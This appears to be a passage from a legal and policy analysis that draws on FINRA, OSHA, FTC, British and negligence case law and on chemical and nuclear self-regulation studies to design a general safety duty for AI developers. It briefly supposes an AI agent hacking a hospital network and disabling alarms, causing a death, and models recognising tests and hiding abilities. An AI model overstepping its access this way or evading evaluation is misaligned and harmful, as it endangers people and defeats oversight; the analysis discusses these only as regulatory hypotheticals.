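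Heath relied on *Buchman*, a 1977 case, to argue that his conduct was unethical only if he acted in bad faith. In *Buchman*, a broker refused to accept shares it had agreed to buy. The SEC had warned brokers that completing such trades might assist a fraud, so the broker had an honest reason to break its contract. The court ruled that a breach of contract was unethical only if the broker acted in bad faith. The court declined to extend that rule to Heath, who had no competing obligation to reveal anything. The distinction is sensible because people often break contracts for respectable reasons, whereas a banker who reveals a client's secret to a competitor has usually done wrong whatever his motives.

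The regulator has less to prove in a follow-on breach than in a stand-alone breach, where it must show unethical conduct or bad faith. In another case that Heath cited, a broker named Nicholas Avello had filed inaccurate reports because a colleague gave him incorrect information. Avello had not acted in bad faith, but he had broken a separate rule, and the Second Circuit explained that such a breach "automatically amounts to a violation" of the broad rule. The PMCPA is more selective about follow-on breaches and often finds that a company broke a specific rule without falling below high standards.

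A stand-alone charge can also fail. The SEC once cleared a broker who had borrowed money from a customer and could not repay it, because he had neither misled nor taken advantage of the customer. The rule therefore excludes some conduct that looks bad. Regulators also cannot rely on professional custom if they cannot say what test they are applying. In the 1990s a different appeals court refused to uphold the SEC's discipline of two accountants because the agency had twice failed to explain what state of mind its rule required.

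AI developers have few customs as settled as a banker's duty of confidentiality. An adjudicator could probably rule without a precedent that falsifying a safety test breaches high standards. It would have more trouble ruling that a developer tested an agent for too few days, since competent engineers disagree about how long is enough. A developer's own safety framework could partly make up for the lack of settled customs, much as J.P. Morgan's code of conduct counted against Heath.

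### Expulsion and government review

Heath did not challenge his penalty, but the heaviest penalty a private body can impose raises a separate constitutional problem. FINRA's enforcement department sought to expel the firm Alpine Securities immediately through an expedited proceeding. Alpine asked a district court to stop the proceeding, and the court refused. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024), the judge reasoned that FINRA is a private entity and that the SEC can review all its decisions.

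Alpine partly won its appeal in November 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington ordered an injunction that stops FINRA from giving effect to an expulsion until the SEC has reviewed it. The court thought that expulsion without prior review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's ability to hand its powers to private bodies, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that the timing of the review mattered because an expelled firm would have to close its securities business at once, and a later victory before the SEC could not undo that. FINRA's other sanctions do not have this effect.

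The ruling was preliminary and did not address whether FINRA's broad rule is too vague. The panel split 2–1 and did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025 (docket *No. 24-904*, 2025).

A voluntary AI standards body would probably avoid this problem, since expulsion would not put a developer out of business. If Congress made membership compulsory, the body would need a government agency to review each expulsion before it took effect. Designers of such a body should plan for a review that takes days rather than months, since a dangerous model could do a lot of harm while the agency decides.

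### Required elements

American employers share even less of a professional ethic than AI developers do, because they range from roofing companies to circuses. Yet the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places an umbrella duty on all of them. Its general duty clause requires them to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring employees, or are likely to. Congress meant the clause to protect employees in unusual circumstances that no specific standard covered yet.

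Courts have made the clause usable by dividing it into elements, each of which the government must prove. The federal appeals court in Washington listed them in the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014):

1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised it as a hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did so.
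4. A feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The fourth element comes largely from *National Realty* (1973), in which a loader swerved off a ramp and killed a foreman who was riding on the outside of it. The company had a policy against riding on equipment, and the government argued that it had not done enough to enforce the policy. The court held that the government must specify the steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to be useful. The company won, even though the hazard was obvious, because the government had offered no evidence of what better training or supervision would have involved.

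Under this requirement, an inspector cannot infer a breach from an accident alone. The clause's wording is absolute, but the court concluded that Congress meant employers to eliminate only preventable hazards. It did not intend strict liability, which would make employers responsible for every accident however careful they had been.

The elements also give employers most of their fair notice. An employer can hardly claim surprise at a hazard that it or its industry already recognised. Some courts add the condition that a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the proposed safeguard was required.

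A case against SeaWorld tested these ideas. In February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show, and she died. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency in the Labor Department, had no standard on contact with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. The agency wanted barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales during performances. An administrative judge upheld the citation but reduced the proposed penalty from $70,000 to $7,000.

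SeaWorld contested two elements, recognition and feasibility. It said that close contact was not a recognised hazard because its training of whales and staff had controlled the risk. The court found plenty of evidence against this in SeaWorld's own files, including special rules for Tilikum, who had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and reports of whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water. Some reports recorded no warning signs before an attack. The court reasoned that SeaWorld's precautions showed it knew of the danger, and that the continuing incidents showed the precautions were inadequate.

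Feasibility was easier to prove because SeaWorld had already adopted the safeguard. After Brancheau's death, it kept trainers away from Tilikum and stopped all deep-water performances with whales. The government asked it to continue these practices and extend them to its other whales. SeaWorld also argued that it had lacked fair notice, but the court said it could have anticipated having to use measures it had applied after earlier incidents.

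A company that records its near misses and tries out safeguards creates much of the evidence for a case against it, while a careless competitor may have no such records. This gives companies an incentive to avoid both practices. The second element reduces this problem by counting what the industry recognises as well as what the employer itself recognises. An AI code could reduce it further by requiring every developer to keep incident records, so that none would gain by not writing them.

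Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He argued that the government could not use the clause against the normal activities of a sport or show. The Labor Department accepted that it could not ban tackling in football or speeding in motor racing. He saw no reasonable way to distinguish these from close contact with whales, which SeaWorld had chosen to make an important part of its shows. In his view, Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted the department to redesign American entertainment.

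The majority replied that construction, logging and firefighting are also dangerous by nature, and that the clause applies to them. Kavanaugh answered that a safer building site still produces a building, whereas in a show the performance is the product. The distinction is fair in principle, but SeaWorld's conduct weakened it, because the company had run its shows without deep-water contact since 2010 and did not claim that this had hurt its profits. The majority did not say whether the clause would cover football, because SeaWorld had not raised the comparison at the proper stage. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on when a danger is too central to an activity for anyone to reasonably require its removal.

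AI developers could make a similar argument, since studying dangerous capabilities requires models that have them. Under the majority's approach, a court would then ask whether the developer could do the same research behind better barriers.

In July 2025 the Labor Department sided with the dissent. *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), its proposal in the Federal Register, would stop OSHA from using the clause against hazards from inherently risky activities that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, if the employer could not remove the hazard without fundamentally altering the activity. The department estimated that this would affect only about 514 employers and save each $1,000 a year. It did not define terms such as "integral" and "fundamentally altering" and asked the public to suggest definitions, so the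 exception could lead to as many arguments about vagueness as the clause itself.

The proposal's legal reasoning could matter more than its direct effects. It relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. A regulator that used a general safety duty to halt the training of a leading AI model would probably face the objection that it lacked such authority, so a legislature that wants the duty to allow this should state it explicitly.

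The department had not adopted the proposal when it came up for public hearings in August 2026. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed it among the proposals due for a hearing. OSHA described the hearings as informal proceedings to gather information, and NASP's *Nothing Is Final Yet* stressed that the proposals were not final. The clause remains in use, and Legal 500's *Getting Ready For Winter Safety Hazards* (November 2026) says OSHA cites employers under it for dangerous exposure to extreme cold, for which no comprehensive standard exists.

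### General principles above detailed rules

SeaWorld had no specific rule on killer whales to follow. British banks had a stronger argument in *British Bankers Association v. Financial Services Authority* (2011), because detailed rules covered the sales in dispute. The banks argued that following those rules should have been enough.

The case concerned payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover a borrower's loan repayments after an illness or job loss. Banks had sold it to many people who did not need it or could never have claimed on it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had detailed rules on selling insurance. It also had eleven general principles, one of which required firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. In 2010 the FSA told firms to consider the principles as well as the rules when they handled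 complaints about past sales.

The banks made three main arguments. Under the FSA's own rulebook, customers could not sue over a breach of a principle, so the banks said it was inconsistent to award compensation for one. They also said that once the FSA had written detailed rules on a subject, it could not use a principle to demand more. Finally, they argued that the FSA was bypassing the separate procedure Parliament had created for industry-wide compensation.

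The High Court in London rejected all three arguments. The judge treated the detailed rules as applications of the principles to particular situations, so a bank that followed a rule could still breach the principle behind it. The bar on lawsuits limited one remedy for a breach but did not remove the duty. The financial ombudsman, who decides individual complaints, must reach a fair and reasonable result and may award compensation where a court could not. The FSA could give guidance on complaints even though a separate procedure existed for industry-wide compensation.

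The banks' concern about predictability was reasonable, because a company that has paid lawyers to check its sales against detailed rules would want a final answer. But the principles were already in force when the banks made the sales, and the FSA had never said that the rules replaced them. If the banks had won, each rule the FSA wrote to clarify its principles would have narrowed them. Banks and other firms eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation for mis-sold policies, though the 2011 ruling was only one of the causes.

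Under OSHA's regulations in the United States, by contrast, an employer that complies with a specific standard also satisfies the general duty clause for the hazard that the standard covers. In 1987, an appeals court recognised an exception for employers that know the standard is inadequate to protect their workers. That compromise might suit AI developers better than either extreme. A developer could normally rely on a required cyberattack test to satisfy the umbrella duty, but not if its engineers had warned that the new model could recognise the test and hide its abilities. Drafters should say which approach they want, since the British ruling shows that a court can favour the umbrella duty when the text is silent.

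### Past breaches and future orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad power to act against "unfair" business practices, and for years it has used that power against companies with poor data security. Two appeals courts considered this use of the power within three years of each other and reached results that look contradictory.

*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) concerned a hotel chain whose computers hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said that the hackers obtained payment details for more than 619,000 customers and that fraudulent charges came to over $10.6 million. It accused Wyndham of failing to use firewalls at critical points, storing card details in readable text and allowing easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed.

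The court held that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute might require, but that the FTC did not have to publish a detailed security standard first. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company can weigh likely harm against benefits for itself. Some cases would be close, but Wyndham's alleged failures were basic, and after the second attack it should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook and its complaints against other companies. The court decided only that the case could proceed, and Wyndham later settled.

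*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) began when a billing manager at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, installed file-sharing software on her work computer. This exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people to other users of the software. The FTC found that LabMD's security had been unreasonable and ordered it to set up and maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had acted unfairly, but refused to enforce the order because the order did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific.

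To explain the problem, the court imagined the FTC later complaining that LabMD had left out some security measure. The FTC's expert would say that a reasonable programme needed the measure, and LabMD's expert would say that it did not. Because the order did not mention the measure, the judge could not punish LabMD for omitting it. If the judge added it to the order, the same dispute would arise over the next measure, and the court would eventually be managing the laboratory's computers.

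The two rulings are compatible because finding a past breach and enforcing an order are different tasks. When the facts are fixed, an adjudicator can hear experts on what the company did and decide whether it was bad enough, without saying exactly where the line is. An order has to guide future conduct, and disobeying it can bring heavy penalties, so the company should be able to tell beforehand what it requires. A duty to keep high standards can therefore be clear enough to support a finding of past breach but too vague to enforce as an order.

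The *LabMD* court suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrower order, such as one requiring the laboratory to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. Wyndham's settlement tied its security programme to the payment-card industry's technical standard, so an assessor could check compliance. The FTC has since written more specific orders. The undertakings under the British medicines code are less precise, but a promise to avoid a "similar breach" at least refers to a published ruling that describes the original breach.

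An order telling an AI developer to "develop its models safely" would almost certainly fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD. If a developer ran a dangerous model unmonitored and an adjudicator found a breach, the adjudicator could instead order the developer to log all of the model's actions and have a named person review every alert within an hour. The umbrella duty would then have to support only the finding of breach.

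### When the whole industry falls short

Courts that rely on professional custom need a way to handle industries whose customs are poor. The best-known one comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American coast when a storm sank the barges. Radio weather forecasts would have warned the captains to seek shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers. Only one tug company generally supplied them.

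Judge Learned Hand ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy without receivers. He accepted that common practice is often a good guide to what is reasonable, but thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. He concluded that courts must have the final say, or companies could set their own legal standard by all being equally careless.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. If American courts ask what is reasonable rather than what is common, they might consult a published framework even though no law requires anyone to follow it. This is plausible, but the case shows only that a developer who follows common practice can still be liable, not that a court would adopt any particular voluntary standard. A negligence claim also normally requires that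 someone has already been harmed.

The radio was also an unusually easy safeguard to judge. It was cheap, it was already on sale, and everyone understood how a storm warning could save a barge. Hand later expressed this kind of comparison as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $20 million and would prevent an accident that costs $10 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of that accident is above 0.2%. One expert might put the chance at 0.01% and another at 1%, and neither would have many past accidents to support the estimate. The formula says exactly what to compare, but it gives the developer little notice when nobody can agree on P.

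### The four elements applied to an AI test

The elements of the general duty clause show where a case against an AI developer would be difficult. Suppose a legislature adopts a similar clause to protect the public from AI systems. A developer then tests whether a new agent will break into other computers without permission. The agent breaks into none during 200 short tasks, and the developer releases it. A month later, a customer gives the agent a maintenance job that lasts several days. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to get a password it needs and disables the system that sends alarms to nurses, and a patient dies.

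The authority must first identify a hazard. It would do better to choose a condition that the developer controls and can change, such as letting the agent run for days with access to outside networks when nobody had tested it on jobs of that length. Defining the hazard as the possibility that the agent would misbehave would be risky. In a 1986 case involving a company called Pelron, OSHA lost after defining a hazard as the possibility that a dangerous chemical might accumulate. No manufacturer could have eliminated that possibility.

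Recognition is also fairly easy to prove if the developer's own safety framework lists unauthorised intrusion as a severe risk. The developer may reply that its test showed the agent was safe, much as SeaWorld relied on its training programme. That reply would fail if the agent had already tried to guess passwords during internal use, but would be stronger if the developer had a clean record and the industry had no experience of similar incidents.

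The patient's death establishes serious harm. If a nurse had noticed the silent alarms in time to save the patient, the authority would have to show that death was likely, which is much harder for a rare kind of accident.

Feasibility is the hardest element. The authority has to name what the developer should have done, and the obvious answer is to test the agent on longer jobs. Suppose the agent breaks into another system in one out of every 2,000 long jobs. If the developer had replaced its 200 short tasks with 200 long ones, the chance of seeing even one intrusion would have been

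1 − (1 − 1/2000)^200 ≈ 9.5%.

The developer would have needed about 6,000 long jobs to raise that chance to 95%. It might have been able to afford them, but it did not know the failure rate beforehand, and there was no accepted practice for how many jobs to run. The authority's expert could say that 6,000 jobs were necessary, while the developer's expert could say that no prudent company would have run so many. In a 2006 case, OSHA failed to establish that the Postal Service should have given letter carriers different reflective clothing, partly because it had not shown that the new clothing would have made a difference. The authority would have the same difficulty showing that a longer AI test would have made a difference, since the agent might have behaved better because it recognised the test.

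Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the developer could not win merely by showing that its competitors also ran short tests. The authority would still need evidence that the better test existed and worked, as the radio did in that case.

The authority could avoid much of this difficulty by naming a different safeguard. The developer could have blocked the agent from every network except the customer's own unless a person approved the connection. That would have reduced the danger whatever caused the agent to misbehave, so the authority would not need to prove that anyone could have predicted the misbehavior. OSHA took this approach with SeaWorld when it asked for barriers instead of better ways to predict what a whale would do. If the developer already restricted its internal agents this way, it could hardly call the restriction infeasible. It might still argue that open access is essential to what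 it sells, which would be more convincing for an agent that books travel than for one that maintains a customer's own computers.

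## Experiments and field studies on conduct under general duties

A court's ruling on whether a company breached a general duty is poor evidence of whether the duty made companies more careful before anything went wrong. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare people or companies under a general duty with others under a more precise duty or none. Some have given volunteers either vague or precise instructions and measured what they did. Others have compared members of a voluntary industry code with similar companies that never joined.

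### Vague and precise wording in the laboratory

A duty's wording may matter less than what people believe others are doing. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) reports experiments on how people respond to legal rules and legal standards. Rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms (shared expectations about how people behave), but their effects differed when participants had that information. Norms of noncompliance had a much greater influence than norms of compliance. In a second study, self-interest interacted with legal ambiguity in a similar way.

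Bad examples have more influence than good ones, which is worrying for a voluntary code. If this holds for companies, one AI developer that openly ignores a duty might outweigh several that follow it. The clauses about rivals in some developers' frameworks make this more likely.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) found that ambiguous rules gave people "wiggle room" to interpret them in their own favour. Rule bending could then spread, because each person who bends a rule gives others a reason to think that doing so is normal.

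People may also fail to meet a vague duty because they do not know how. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked participants to edit a document. The eight versions of the task had either detailed or general instructions, with or without monitoring, and with or without an appeal to good faith. The researchers expected detailed instructions with monitoring to increase compliance but harm performance and trust, and detailed instructions to work better alongside an appeal to good faith. Participants given detailed instructions performed better than those given general ones, at least in a task like this where people needed guidance.

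Complying with specific rules doesn't guarantee good work, since an editor can correct every kind of error on a list and still leave a confusing document. The experiment supports specific rules for tasks like editing, where competent people already know what good work involves, but nobody yet knows what it involves in testing models for deception.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Officers applying a less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company, than those applying a more precise one. They also agreed with one another more.

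A precise accounting standard can encourage aggressive reporting. Suppose a rule requires a company to record a lease as debt if the lease covers at least 75% of a machine's useful life. A company that wants to hide the debt can negotiate a lease for 74% and still comply. If the standard instead requires the company to record the debt whenever it has in substance bought the machine, its officers can't defend leaving the debt out by citing the 74% term.

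The officers' agreement is also surprising, because the usual complaint about vague standards is that competent people will apply them differently. But financial officers share years of training and practice, so the result fits Braithwaite's argument that experienced people can make a principle predictable. The officers may also have agreed because they were all being cautious, which does not show that they were right.

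### Whether vagueness restrains or excuses

These results conflict less if people's conduct depends on who, if anyone, will judge their interpretation of a rule. A financial officer who chooses a flattering interpretation may have to defend it to an auditor, a regulator or a court, so uncertainty about the standard is a risk to the officer. If nobody checks, a person interpreting an ambiguous rule can treat the same uncertainty as permission. Calfee and Craswell's model of uncertain legal standards includes both incentives, since a company may fear liability or hope to escape it.

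One accounting result fits this explanation badly. Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts. A strong committee made officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the imprecise one. If officers were cautious under the imprecise standard because they feared review, a stronger committee should have made them more cautious. They may have been thinking of regulators and courts rather than their own board, or they may already have been about as cautious as they would get.

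The explanation is still the most plausible one, and it is uncomfortable for AI frameworks because a developer that decides for itself whether its model's risk is "acceptable" is in much the same position as someone interpreting an ambiguous rule alone. Adding an outside adjudicator might therefore change the effect of the wording even if the wording itself stayed the same.

### A chemical industry code without sanctions

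Most of the field evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in October 1989. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the association wanted to win back the public's trust.

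The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembled a layered AI code. One of its ten guiding principles required members to operate their plants in a way that protected the environment and people's health and safety. Beneath the principles were six codes with more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that these codes specified activities rather than results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they should be, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

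Enforcement was gentle, and one board member called it a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed an annual assessment of their own company's progress and sent it to the association. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had expelled no member for failing to meet the programme's requirements, partly because antitrust law restricts how companies can punish their competitors.

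There was hope that this would work because executives who met regularly might shame poor performers and share useful techniques, and members might gradually care more about pollution. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the three problems behind the pessimistic view. Poor performers may join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), members may do less than they promised because nobody can see the difference (moral hazard), and any company can benefit from the industry's improved reputation while leaving the work to others (free riding).

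King and Lenox tested these views with federal data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join the programme, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small but statistically significant, at about 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4.

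The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have done more to improve non-members' performance, by drawing public attention to the companies that had not signed. Someone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the programme.

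### Selection effects

Comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction because companies choose whether to join, which creates a selection effect. Suppose that safe plants have one accident per 100 plants each year and hazardous plants have five. If only the owners of hazardous plants join a code, and it reduces their rate from five to four, members will still have four times the accident rate of non-members. If only the owners of safe plants join, members will have one-fifth the accident rate of non-members even if the code does nothing.

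King and Lenox accounted for differences between members and non-members partly by controlling for size, visibility and past pollution, and partly with a fixed-effects model. That model compares each company with itself over time, which removes any difference between companies that stays constant. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had no benefit than that it did harm.

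A fixed-effects model can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. In an early draft of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It used instrumental variables, which are facts that affect whether a company joins Responsible Care but should have no other effect on pollution at the plant being studied. One source was the company's other plants. For example, if local politics forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, so its Louisiana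 plant would be more likely to come under the programme. The New Jersey politics should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The method fails if companies transfer cleaner technology between plants, because the New Jersey clean-up would then directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the model. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution intensity (roughly, pollution per employee) and put the increase at 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis.

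It is less clear why a safety code would make pollution worse. King and Lenox thought membership might act as insurance, since a company accused of causing damage could say it had followed accepted practice. A company with that protection would have less reason to spend money on cleaner production. The studies measured emissions, not managers' motives, so they can't confirm this explanation.

### Fewer accidents

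The same programme may have prevented accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. But after correcting for selection into the programme, they estimated that membership had prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

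The correction relied on federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. Companies that already had to cut these pollutants faced little extra cost from the code's pollution requirements, so they were more likely to join. The researchers argued that equipment for cleaning exhaust air does not affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes. That is reasonable for filters and incinerators, but a company might also reduce emissions by redesigning a whole process in a way that makes it safer.

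Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the size of the reduction, estimated at 69%, is doubtful. The estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. It was also significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than researchers usually prefer. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

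The researchers attributed the different results for accidents and pollution to what each costs the company. Accidents lead to legal claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some of them fairly cheaply by paying closer attention. Workers also have an interest in their own safety. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Responsible Care drew executives' attention to preventing accidents, which was already in their interest, but it was too weak to make them reduce pollution against their interest.

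### Adding outside certification

The association tried peer review before it required independent checks. From 1996, teams from other chemical companies examined how a member was running the programme, but they did not audit the company or identify breaches of regulations. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how an advocacy group tested the programme's openness in 1992 by phoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only about a tenth answered all nine. In 1998, after peer review had begun, only a quarter were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

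In 2002 the association decided to require members to obtain independent third-party certification from 2005. They had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King said that a federal report had credited research he did with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme.

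Li and colleagues tested the effect of certification by studying 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. They used a difference-in-difference method, which compares the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same years. For example, if accidents fell by three per 1,000 facilities among members and by two among non-members, the method would attribute only the difference of one per 1,000 to certification. This removes trends that affect the whole industry, but it assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without certification.

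Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The programme itself also had no significant effect in this later period, so its earlier success may have faded or other companies may have caught up. Li and colleagues suggested that plants already had enough reason to prevent accidents and that an inspector's certificate added little.

Certification had more room to help with pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after certification began. Li and colleagues cited an earlier version as some evidence that members' plants raised their emissions in the programme's early years, then cut them by a larger amount after certification. They also cited studies that found improvements at facilities externally certified under ISO 14001, an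 international environmental standard.

Certification seems most useful, then, for duties that companies would prefer to neglect. Its effect also depends on what the certifier checks. An auditor who confirms only that a company has a waste-reduction plan will approve even a trivial plan, such as using less paper. The "as intended" audits in the September 2026 White House pledge have a similar weakness.

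### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging case for people who want AI companies to regulate themselves. Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees told its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to how an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against every operator.

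INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to examine how each plant operates. It gives the plant a confidential rating and lets chief executives see how they compare with their peers, which puts pressure on those at the bottom. The ratings also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank with inspectors, but it means the public cannot check whether INPO is too lenient.

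The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes INPO's private pressure more effective. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment with the commission, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its permission to operate.

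Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but his book is a case history and can't isolate the cause. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were learning from experience. Peer review, ratings, insurance and government pressure arrived close together, so nobody can say how much any one of them would have improved safety on its own.

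INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care. It oversaw fewer companies, and King and Lenox point out that government regulation reduced economic competition among them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but was unlikely to lose customers to the utility in the next state.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel looked more systematically at how a regulator in the background affects self-regulation. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and asked which of those that had promised to police themselves later improved their compliance.

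Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to reform if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that promises to reform because a penalty is imminent may mainly want to avoid the penalty. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, even though they had the most to improve.

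This seems to clash with the common reading of Responsible Care, that a code without sanctions will fail. The findings are compatible if companies respond to the steady prospect that somebody will discover a breach, even when no threat prompted their promise. King and Lenox concluded that a code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to evaluate a company's performance. An outsider with authority but no information would not be enough. An AI company that signs a pledge to head off legislation resembles the facilities that promised under threat, so its signature is weaker evidence of what it will do.

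### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

No experiment or field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a general safety duty changes what AI developers do, so the evidence comes from other settings. The laboratory studies show how individuals interpret unclear instructions when little is at stake, whereas AI developers are organisations with lawyers, investors and internal disagreements, and most can rewrite their own frameworks. The financial officers are more like the people who would apply an umbrella duty, because they make similar judgments at work. But their decisions in the experiments couldn't lower a real company's share price or make it fall behind a rival.

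Chemical companies are a better match in some ways. They had a shared reputation to protect, as AI developers do, and their code, Responsible Care, combined broad principles with self-assessment. But enough companies stayed outside the code for researchers to make comparisons, and federal law required plants to report their emissions whether or not their companies had joined. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to adopt a code at the same time. If every leading AI developer signs a framework, researchers will have no leading non-signers to compare them with.

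The small number of developers is a problem even with good records. Six developers observed for ten years provide only 60 company-years, whereas the accident study had 23,780 plant-years. If a duty reduced each developer's annual chance of a severe incident from 5% to 2.5%, the expected number of incidents over the decade would fall from 3 to 1.5, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

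The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest match to the AI industry in number of companies, but the least like it in how those companies compete. An AI developer that delays a model for six months can lose customers and researchers to a rival, and no AI regulator can shut a developer down the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. INPO therefore shows that a few companies can hold one another to demanding standards, but not that they can do so while racing one another without a strong regulator.

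The contrast between pollution and accidents may be more useful, because it depends on incentives that AI developers also have. A developer already wants to stop thieves from copying its models, so a broad duty to protect them might work mainly by drawing executives' attention to the problem. Holding back a profitable model because it could help a stranger make a weapon is more like reducing pollution, since the developer gives up the profit and other people receive most of the benefit. The chemical studies suggest that an umbrella duty without outside checks would do little to make developers hold such models back.

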